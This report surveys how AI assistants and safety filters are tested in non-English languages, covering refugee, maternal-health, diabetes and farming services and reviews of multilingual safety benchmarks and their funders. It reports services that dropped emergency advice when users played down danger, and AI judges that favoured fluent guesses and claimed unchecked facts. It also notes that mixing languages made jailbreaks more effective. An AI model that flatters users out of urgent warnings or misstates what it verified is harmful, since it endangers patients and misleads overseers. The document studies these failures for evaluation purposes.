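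## How deployers check AI in local languages

The EU's heaviest duties on deployers have not taken effect, so most of the checking deployers do today is voluntary. A few deployers have published detailed accounts of what they tested and what went wrong.

### The same policy in English and Farsi

A charity that advises refugees can write its own safety policy and have a filter apply it. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani), a study from Mozilla's AI company, tested how well this works in Farsi. It used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each in English and Farsi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small Mistral model answered all 60 versions. Three configurable filters then judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi,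 also scored the answers.

The table gives average scores from that author and from a filter called FlowJudge, where 5 is fully safe and 1 is harmful.

| Answers | Human | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
| Gemini, in Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o, in English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o, in Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
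| Mistral, in English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Mistral, in Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Human evaluators scored all three models lower in Farsi than in English, but FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave GPT-4o and Mistral higher scores in Farsi. A charity that relied on those FlowJudge scores would have concluded that its Farsi service was safer than its English one.

Changing only the language of the policy should not change a filter's scores, but it moved Glider's by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 78 of 180 cases. Glider ran only once, so some of these swings may be random. Its scores were usually closer to the human ones when the policy was in English, which fits the UbuntuGuard results for African languages. FlowJudge's scores shifted by 2 points in only three cases, though it gave high marks to nearly everything. The third filter, which used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, changed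 its verdict in about 15 per cent of cases.

The filters' explanations were also unreliable. Glider criticised an answer for misdescribing people whom the answer never mentioned. In another case, using the Farsi policy, it treated a user as Syrian although the user had given no nationality. None of the filters could look anything up, yet they described answers as factually accurate. When an Iranian in Milan asked about the deadline for appealing against a rejected asylum claim, the models gave inconsistent figures of around 15 and 30 days, but FlowJudge still passed an answer as factual and fully compliant.

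An ordinary safety policy, even perfectly translated, would miss some of the dangers in refugee work. Telling a political refugee to contact their embassy sounds harmless, but it could expose them to arrest. A refugee charity knows this and can put it in the policy, ideally with examples in Farsi of safe and unsafe answers. The study is small and has one human rater, so the exact gaps may not hold up, but it gives deployers a good reason to have a Farsi speaker check a filter before they trust it.

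### Four services in use

People who use a live service leave out details, change their minds and switch languages halfway through a sentence. Four services have published accounts of how they cope with this:

- Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women in India.
- Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested three WhatsApp health services, including a diabetes coach for women in Kenya.
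- Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi.
- Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, report tests for FarmerChat, a farming assistant from the nonprofit Digital Green.

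| | MATRI | Kenyan diabetes coach | AI Consult | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch | ChatGPT and Google's MedGemma, tested separately | GPT-4o | Experiments with several, including GPT-4o Mini |
| Local testing | 150 cases each in English, Hindi and Assamese | Simulated users based on real ones, some mixing Swahili and English | Audit of 100 cases, then a study of 39,849 visits | 11,966 expert-checked answers for Bihar, India |
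| Filter | Emergency checks before and after the model writes an answer | Rules that send emergencies to hospital or a clinician | Red, yellow and green alerts | Reviewers exclude answers that recommend banned pesticides |
| Human review | Three experts before launch, weekly monitoring after it | Clinical team receives flagged conversations | Clinicians make every decision | Four farming experts |
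| Failures found | Missed 31 of 270 cases that needed care | Withdrew emergency advice in 7 of 9 scenarios | Clinicians often ignored alerts at first | About 6 contradictions of expert advice in 200 pesticide questions, before fine-tuning |
| Who paid | US National Science Foundation supported the research | No funder named | OpenAI funded the study | Gates Foundation and German government, among others |

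MATRI has the clearest results by language. Out of about 45 immediate emergencies tested in each language, the system missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. In five English, six Hindi and three Assamese cases, it recognised the emergency but told the woman to seek care the same day instead of at once. The total number of errors was similar across the languages (five, seven and six), but the Assamese errors were more serious. With so few cases, that difference could be chance.

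Experts wrote MATRI's emergency messages in advance so that the model could not get them wrong, but at first the messages existed only in English. A woman who described heavy bleeding in Assamese could therefore have received a correct warning that she couldn't read. A deployer can fix this by translating a few messages, without changing the model.

Jha and colleagues also had to correct their AI judge, which at first agreed with experts only 68.3 per cent of the time. It marked advice from Indian medical guidelines as wrong and rated fluent guesses above an honest "I don't know". Agreement rose substantially when they gave the judge the guideline passages behind each answer.

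### When the user plays down the danger

Mittal and colleagues had a Claude model play the users, with personalities and ways of writing that local staff had checked against real conversations. The services usually recognised an emergency at first, but then agreed with the simulated user when she played it down. Single-question tests would not have revealed this fault, which was the main one they found.

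In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. The Kenyan service correctly treated this as urgent, but when she said that babies sleep a lot, it told her that a couple of small movements "can be normal". After several rounds of changes, it kept to its emergency advice in every such scenario, even when a user said that her midwife disagreed.

The South African service, which gives advice on children's hearing, improved less. In a case of suspected meningitis, the repaired version refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe. But it never advised anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

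The Indian service screens people for a breathing programme. With MedGemma as its base model, it sorted every English conversation correctly but repeatedly missed short qualifying phrases in Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English. For example, it missed *sirf ek hafte se* ("only for a week"), which could decide whether a person was fit to join.

These tests have weaknesses. One clinician set the correct answers for Kenya and another for South Africa, and the Kenyan clinical lead disputed how serious one error was. The team added scenarios as it went, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. The team also did not report Kenya's Swahili scores separately.

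### Errors before the model sees the question

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reviews five farming services in Kenya and Bihar, including FarmerChat. Most of the five translate a farmer's question into English, find an answer and translate it back. Spoken questions also pass through speech recognition, and each step can introduce an error.

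In Hindi, the system mistook one common pronunciation of "mushroom" for a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, so it looked up the wrong subject. Translation software also confused some spellings of *dhaan*, meaning rice paddy, with a word for money. A filter that checked only the final answer might have missed the mushroom error, because sensible advice about mosquitoes wouldn't break any safety rules.

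The services worked reasonably well in English, Hindi and Swahili, but Gikuyu, a major Kenyan language, was much harder. Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained what was then the best Gikuyu speech recognition model. But machine translations of its transcripts often made little sense, possibly because the programs wrote Gikuyu's accent marks differently.

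FarmerChat's published safety tests are also narrower than the service. The app supports 15 languages and has received more than 10 million questions, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, one of its funders. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments on English questions about farming in India. On 200 pesticide questions, a fine-tuned model paired with a second model to phrase its answers contradicted expert advice about three times, compared with about six for standard models. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the error rate may not be the same for questions in Swahili.

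### Useful and safe are different findings

The strongest evidence that an assistant helps comes from a trial of AI Consult. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and doctors who did not know which clinicians had it rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Among their patients, 3.8 per cent said they felt no better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference was not significant.

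Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. iAfrica, a news site, reports that two patients died during the study and that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths. Alerts help only if clinicians act on them, and in the first month, visits by clinicians who saw the alerts ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits by colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

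None of this measures safety in Swahili. AI Consult works from clinicians' notes, so a clinician has already interpreted what the patient said. That makes it a safer design than a chatbot that patients use directly, but we can learn little from its results about how safe such a chatbot would be.

Jacaranda Health, one of the nonprofits behind the Kano pilot, serves patients directly through a text-message service in Kenya. The service has used AI to sort messages by urgency since 2019, according to IDRC, a Canadian public funder. Urgent cases go to human staff. With funding from IDRC and Google's charitable arm, Jacaranda built a Swahili model called UlizaLlama on Meta's Llama 3 and completed it in 2024, the news site Context reports.

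AI4D, a development programme that IDRC supports, credits the service with reaching three million mothers and raising attendance at prenatal check-ups by 20 per cent. It also says that 90 per cent of high-risk cases now reach hospital care. These figures, even if accurate, do not measure how often the service gives wrong answers in Swahili. The 90 per cent figure also depends on how Jacaranda counts high-risk cases, because a woman whose message the system misread may not be counted.

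User satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), 96 per cent of 450 Kenyan users said the FarmerChat app had improved their farming. Half of the respondents had a university-level education, and the survey had no comparison group of farmers without the app. Only 49 per cent of the actions farmers reported taking matched the app's advice even partly, so some farmers may have credited the app with decisions it did not recommend.

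A randomised pilot compared MATRI with an older question-answering system, assigning about 15,000 women to each. Women with MATRI sent 1.57 times as many messages. This does not establish better health, as Jha and colleagues note, and more messages also create more chances for a wrong answer.

### An outside review of Meta's Arabic moderation

Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier. In May 2021, during fighting in Israel and Gaza, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were wrongly removing their posts. Meta, which owns both, commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

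At the time of the fighting, Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Posts in some Arabic dialects may also have gone to reviewers who did not understand them. An outsourced worker had blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, after confusing it with the name of an armed group on an American sanctions list.

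Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and it introduced a Hebrew classifier. The Arabic classifier shows that a filter in a language does not guarantee fair treatment for its speakers. BSR could compare moderation in Arabic and Hebrew because Meta gave it internal data. A health charity could likewise remove patients' details from a sample of its conversations and let a university count the errors in each language.

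### Whose results reach the public

The organisations behind these accounts are unusually well equipped. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had its own quality team. MATRI's partners included Carnegie Mellon University and a hospital. The programme behind the five farming services was funded by the Gates Foundation and chose its first four teams from more than 100 applications. A small charity with one programmer probably tests less and is much less likely to write a paper about its tests.

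Many of the researchers also have an interest in the results. OpenAI helped to analyse the study of a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. *SIM-UT* has two co-authors who work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing method. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and both teams reported embarrassing faults. But an organisation that closes a service after it gives a dangerous answer has little reason to publish anything.

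Users may not report the worst errors either. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy. A woman who wants to hear that her bleeding is harmless may well give a thumbs-up to a dangerous answer that falsely reassures her.

The studies of AI Consult and MATRI each had a comparison group, but neither comparison measured harmful answers in a local language. To judge whether a Hausa assistant does more good than harm, researchers would also need to know what women do without it.

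### What deployers can check and repair alone

Several of the most dangerous faults in the Kenyan diabetes service came from the software around the model, not the model itself. The software closed a conversation whenever the user sent a polite reply such as *sawa*, Swahili for "OK", even if she had just described a possible emergency. In another case, the service referred a woman to a clinician and returned her to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the AI nor a person. The team fixed both faults by changing its own software; better instructions to the model did not help.

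Deployers can also write test cases, translate emergency messages and decide which conversations a nurse must see. A test the size of MATRI's has 150 cases. If a Hausa-speaking nurse spends ten minutes on each, the test takes 25 hours and costs $750 at $30 an hour. It would reveal a large gap between Hausa and English but not a small one. The charity could include an innocent question about *shinkafar bera* and a user who insists that she has eaten it before without getting ill.

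Publishing instructions and tests would let other services reuse them. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, includes the full instructions given to the model. One instruction is to treat every clinical question as within its scope, which guards against the model refusing questions it should answer.

Deployers have much less control over how well a model understands a language. The Indian breathing service could switch from MedGemma to Claude, or train MedGemma, which is open-weight, on more Hindi. With a closed model, a deployer can add rules for phrases it knows the model misses, but it depends on the developer to fix the rest. Deployers may also pay more for a worse service, since Song and colleagues report that AI in low-resource languages can cost up to five times as much as in English.

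Test results also go out of date when the model changes. MATRI's team ran its controlled experiments with GPT-4-Turbo but launched the service with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 61 per cent of the warnings in its emergency test came from the check on the finished answer, so a model that words its answers differently could trigger different warnings. Mittal and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after every model update. Their simulated conversations take a few hours to run, so even a small team could repeat them if the developer announced each update and kept the old version available until the tests were finished.

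## Who produces and pays for safety tests and filters

Few deployers have the time or money to write a full safety test, so most rely on tests and filters that others have published. Four research teams have reviewed this work and counted the languages and methods in detail, but they did not count the funders, so finding out who pays means looking at individual projects.

### Mustafa and Wu's review

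Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 27 measure safety and 10 measure capabilities such as reasoning or answering questions in a particular language. Benchmarks could earn 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine dimensions, two of which apply only to safety. The table gives average scores for the 27 safety benchmarks.

| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|
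| Native data | Text that mostly originated in the language | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic tests of both or either | 0.44 |
| Scarce text | A method for dealing with the shortage | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Local design from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Categories that come from the place itself | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Local people take part throughout | 0.78 |
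| Results by language | A full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 |
| Over-refusal | A measured rate of false alarms | 0.93 |
| Practical use | Use in a live service | 0.78 |

Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 capability benchmarks. The comparison is a little unfair because Mustafa and Wu included the capability benchmarks as models of good method, mostly from work on Africa, India or Latin America. But the capability benchmarks show that people can build tests in these languages. The Indian company Krutrim used its own linguists for a capability benchmark in 22 Indian languages, and no Indian safety benchmark is on that scale.

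Eighteen of the safety benchmarks score zero for dialect and code-switching, and only three earn full marks. One of the three, CSRT, found that mixing languages within a sentence made attacks 46.7 per cent more successful than English-only attacks. The other two, RabakBench and SGToxicGuard, come from Singapore, and Mustafa and Wu partly credit the government's investment in AI safety.

Only five benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically. S-Eval is the only benchmark validated in production. An industrial partner used it for automated safety tests. Another 19 benchmarks have some link to practice; for example, their builders tested filters already in use or released a filter that others could run.

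Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu then rescored 12 of them without seeing the original scores. They agreed exactly on 51 per cent of 98 scores and came within one point on 92 per cent, though close agreement is likely on a scale with only three values. Their kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was a moderate 0.43. They settled the 48 disagreements by checking the original papers, which changed 18 scores, and then tightened the definitions that had caused the most disagreement.

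Scores this rough can show a large gap, such as the neglect of dialect, but a difference of one or two points between two benchmarks' totals means little. Agreement also varied by dimension, from 0.71 for local harm categories to 0.21 for dialect and 0.18 for practical use.

### Local knowledge and practical use

Mustafa and Wu find three common designs:

- Participatory native benchmarks, such as AfriHate, AraSafe and BengaliMoralBench, rely on native speakers for most of their content. They do best on culture, but they are expensive, narrow and far from everyday use.
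- Transcreated hybrids, such as RTP-LX, RabakBench and IndoSafety, combine native or professionally rewritten text with translated or machine-written text. They have the best balance of strengths, but they are complicated to build.
- Synthetic adaptations, such as CultureGuard and DuoGuard, use software to produce examples in bulk. They cover many languages cheaply but score no more than 1 out of 6 for cultural grounding.

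The most culturally grounded tests therefore tend to be the furthest from practical use. The individual scores support this only weakly. Of the nine safety benchmarks that earned at least 4 of the 6 points for cultural grounding, four scored zero for practical use, compared with three of the other 18. The pattern depends on a handful of benchmarks and on the dimension with the lowest agreement.

RabakBench and RTP-LX both scored 5 out of 6 for culture and still have a link to practice. RabakBench comes from a government technology agency and RTP-LX from Microsoft, and both organisations run AI services that need filters. University researchers usually have no service of their own, which may explain the trade-off between culture scores and links to practice better than local knowledge does.

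Culturally grounded tests can find failures that simpler ones miss. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53 per cent of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test that includes values such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 per cent on two simpler Chinese tests. FLAMES also used more adversarial prompts, so culture may explain only part of the difference.

### What a test costs

The best evidence on cost comes from *RTP-LX* (2024), by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft. They took 1,000 English prompts from Reddit and hired one professional per language to rewrite them in 28 languages. A translator could replace George Washington with Toussaint Louverture for Haitian readers, for example. For most languages, the team added 50 to 100 prompts without swear words that could still lead to answers native speakers would find offensive. Three other professionals then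 labelled the results.

The transcreators earned $19 to $54 an hour and the labellers $10 to $46.50, depending partly on where they lived. De Wynter and colleagues give no total, but a rough estimate is possible:

| Work for one language | Assumed time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting 1,100 prompts | 3 minutes each, or 55 hours | $1,045 to $2,970 |
| Labelling 2,200 prompts and completions | 1 minute each for three people, or 110 hours | $1,100 to $5,115 |
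| Total | 165 hours | $2,145 to $8,085 |

Even if the true figure were several times higher, a large company could easily afford to add Hausa. The wages of translators and labellers therefore do not explain why Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language in RTP-LX, or why most of the dataset's other languages are well resourced.

Recruiting and training people to label text can add costs beyond their wages. Muhammad and colleagues could not find labelers for African languages on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, the usual websites for hiring them, so they had to recruit and train native speakers. A lead for each language checked the work.

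Annotators' pay varies widely. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) reports €20 an hour for annotators in Germany and $5.80 for those in Ethiopia, which was more than someone with a master's degree typically earned there. According to *Aya Model* (2024), Cohere paid its annotators, including those who rated harmful answers, 30 Canadian dollars an hour. A funder can buy far more hours at Ethiopian rates, but a company that pays them can expect criticism for getting its safety work cheaply from poorer countries.

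Some projects offer academic credit instead of money. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a capability benchmark, let contributors choose between co-authorship and a base rate of $0.50 to $0.70 per question. The rate is low partly because contributors can take questions from existing exams, whereas safety tests need material that exams don't contain, such as lists of local poisons. Co-authorship also appeals less to people outside academia, such as nurses, than to doctoral students.

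### Where the other reviews agree and clash

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at NASK, a Polish national research institute. Lemofouet and colleagues published their literature review in August 2026.

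| Review | What the reviewers counted | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 28% proved irrelevant | English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024 |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 | 111 languages; 86% of studies only ran tests; 11 proposed ways to reduce harm |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | 50 studies out of about 1,500 records | Fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions |

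The reviewers agree that English dominates safety research and that many tests in other languages begin as English prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues add that researchers test models far more often than they try to repair them. Their review covers datasets in 111 languages. About 90 per cent of the datasets include at least one of the best-resourced languages, while fewer than 8 per cent include any language from the group with almost no digital text.

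Academic incentives may add to the imbalance. Yong and colleagues found that papers on a single language other than English were 46 per cent more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are generally less prestigious than the main conferences. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

In their review, Krasnodębska and colleagues at NASK write that small models fine-tuned for a particular language are often safer than larger multilingual ones. But in newer tests in Arabic and African languages, leading general models were safer than regional ones. The NASK team gives no figures for its claim, and the studies they reviewed end in mid-2025, so the newer tests are better evidence about current models.

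The counts also depend on what each team calls safety research. Yong and colleagues searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", and AfriHate's abstract contains neither word. Mustafa and Wu include AfriHate, but Lemofouet and colleagues name only three African safety benchmarks and leave it out, even though its lead author, Muhammad, co-wrote their review.

Both 2026 literature reviews have smaller weaknesses. Lemofouet and colleagues used a Claude model to cut 242 candidate papers to 70, though they report that checks of the rejected papers found nothing useful. They also criticise earlier reviews for lacking a formal systematic method, without mentioning the one from NASK. Krasnodębska and colleagues say they left out papers on a single language, but their chart shows ten datasets that cover only one language. They also calculate some percentages from a total of 42 studies instead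 of 43, which makes little difference.

### Twelve projects and their backers

The reviews do not count funders, so the table below takes three projects from each of four groups: large companies, African languages, Qatar and Singapore. All 12 have an identifiable builder and source of support. The table shows how the roles combine, but not each group's share of the field, because every group has the same number of projects. "Known use" means documented use by a developer, deployer or other research team, beyond the builders' own tests.

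| Project | Builder | Money or other support | Base model, or models that helped to build it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (test) | Microsoft | Microsoft | GPT-4 wrote harmful completions | Source of Arabic prompts for SalamahBench |
| CultureGuard (filter) | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Mixtral rewrote examples | Comparisons by researchers |
| Qwen3Guard (filter) | Alibaba | Alibaba | Alibaba's Qwen | Judge for SalamahBench |
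| AfriHate (test and training data) | 23 institutions, many of them African | Lacuna Fund | None for the labels; native speakers supplied them | Research on language models |
| UbuntuGuard (test and training data) | Team with a lead author at Brown University | Google's Amplify Initiative; computing from Modal | GPT-5 wrote the rules | None documented |
| AfriGuard (test and filter) | Masakhane researchers and a Cohere Labs author | Lacuna Fund and Google.org; model access from Cohere Labs | Grok 3 wrote scenarios | None documented |
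| AraSafe (test) | QCRI | State-backed institute | None for the main test; native speakers wrote it | None documented |
| FanarGuard (filter) | QCRI | State-backed institute | Alibaba, Google and Cohere models scored examples | Comparison by SalamahBench's builders |
| AlbanianLLMSafety (test) | Northwestern University in Qatar | Qatar National Research Fund | None; Google Translate supplied English versions | None documented |
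| SEA-SafeguardBench (test) | AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC | Singapore's National Research Foundation | GPT-4o wrote answers | Tests of SEA-Guard filters |
| RabakBench (test) | Singapore's government technology agency and a local university | Government agency | Several AI models labelled and translated examples | None documented |
| LionGuard 2 (filter) | The same agency and university researchers | Government agency | A small classifier | The government's AI Guardian platform |

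A project can count under more than one role:

| Role | Projects |
|---|---|
| Regional researchers helped to build it | 7 |
| A company supplied money, staff, data or computing | 6 |
| A government or state-backed body supplied money or staff | 6 |
| A philanthropic fund supplied money | 2 |

Regional researchers therefore took part in most of these projects, but rarely without state or company backing. Some of the funding counted as philanthropic also came from corporate or public sources. The Lacuna Fund's money for AfriHate came from the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and Canada's publicly funded IDRC.

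All six projects with state support come from Qatar or Singapore. The three African-language projects relied mainly on foreign foundations and companies. Nigeria's government has backed a language model, N-ATLaS, but none of these three projects.

Only LionGuard 2 is documented as being used in a live service. Its builder is part of the government that runs the service, so it did not have to persuade an outside customer to adopt it. Microsoft was in a similar position with RTP-LX, whose harm categories are close to those of its own Azure filter, but de Wynter and colleagues report no change to that filter as a result of the test.

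*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) shows that a grant from a funder in one region can pay for safeguards in another. It contains 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts are in standard Albanian, and the team admits they may miss dangers that people describe in dialect or slang. The team reports no results from any model, and researchers have to request the data. Albanian speakers will benefit only if someone else runs the test and a developer acts on the results.

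### What the counts miss

Companies do safety work that they never publish. Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it. Qwen3Guard's good results in Tamil suggest that Alibaba invested heavily in multilingual data, but a count of papers cannot measure that investment.

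The reviews also rely heavily on English publications. Lemofouet and colleagues included only English-language studies, and Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that they may have missed work in other languages and regional journals. All four reviews would be unlikely to include a test that a Korean ministry described only in Korean, or a hospital's private list of dangerous answers in Hausa.

The four reviews also omit recent work such as TukaBench, a June 2026 test of jailbreaks in African languages, which Azime and colleagues cited that October. The shortage of African benchmarks may therefore be shrinking faster than the reviews suggest.

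Counting papers also gives a brief mention of a language the same weight as a thorough study of it. Afrikaans appears in one of the papers that Yong and colleagues reviewed, alongside about 30 other languages. Authors who submit papers to ACL conferences can record which languages they studied, but the organisers keep that information private. Yong and colleagues want the organisers to publish it, which would make later counts easier and more complete.
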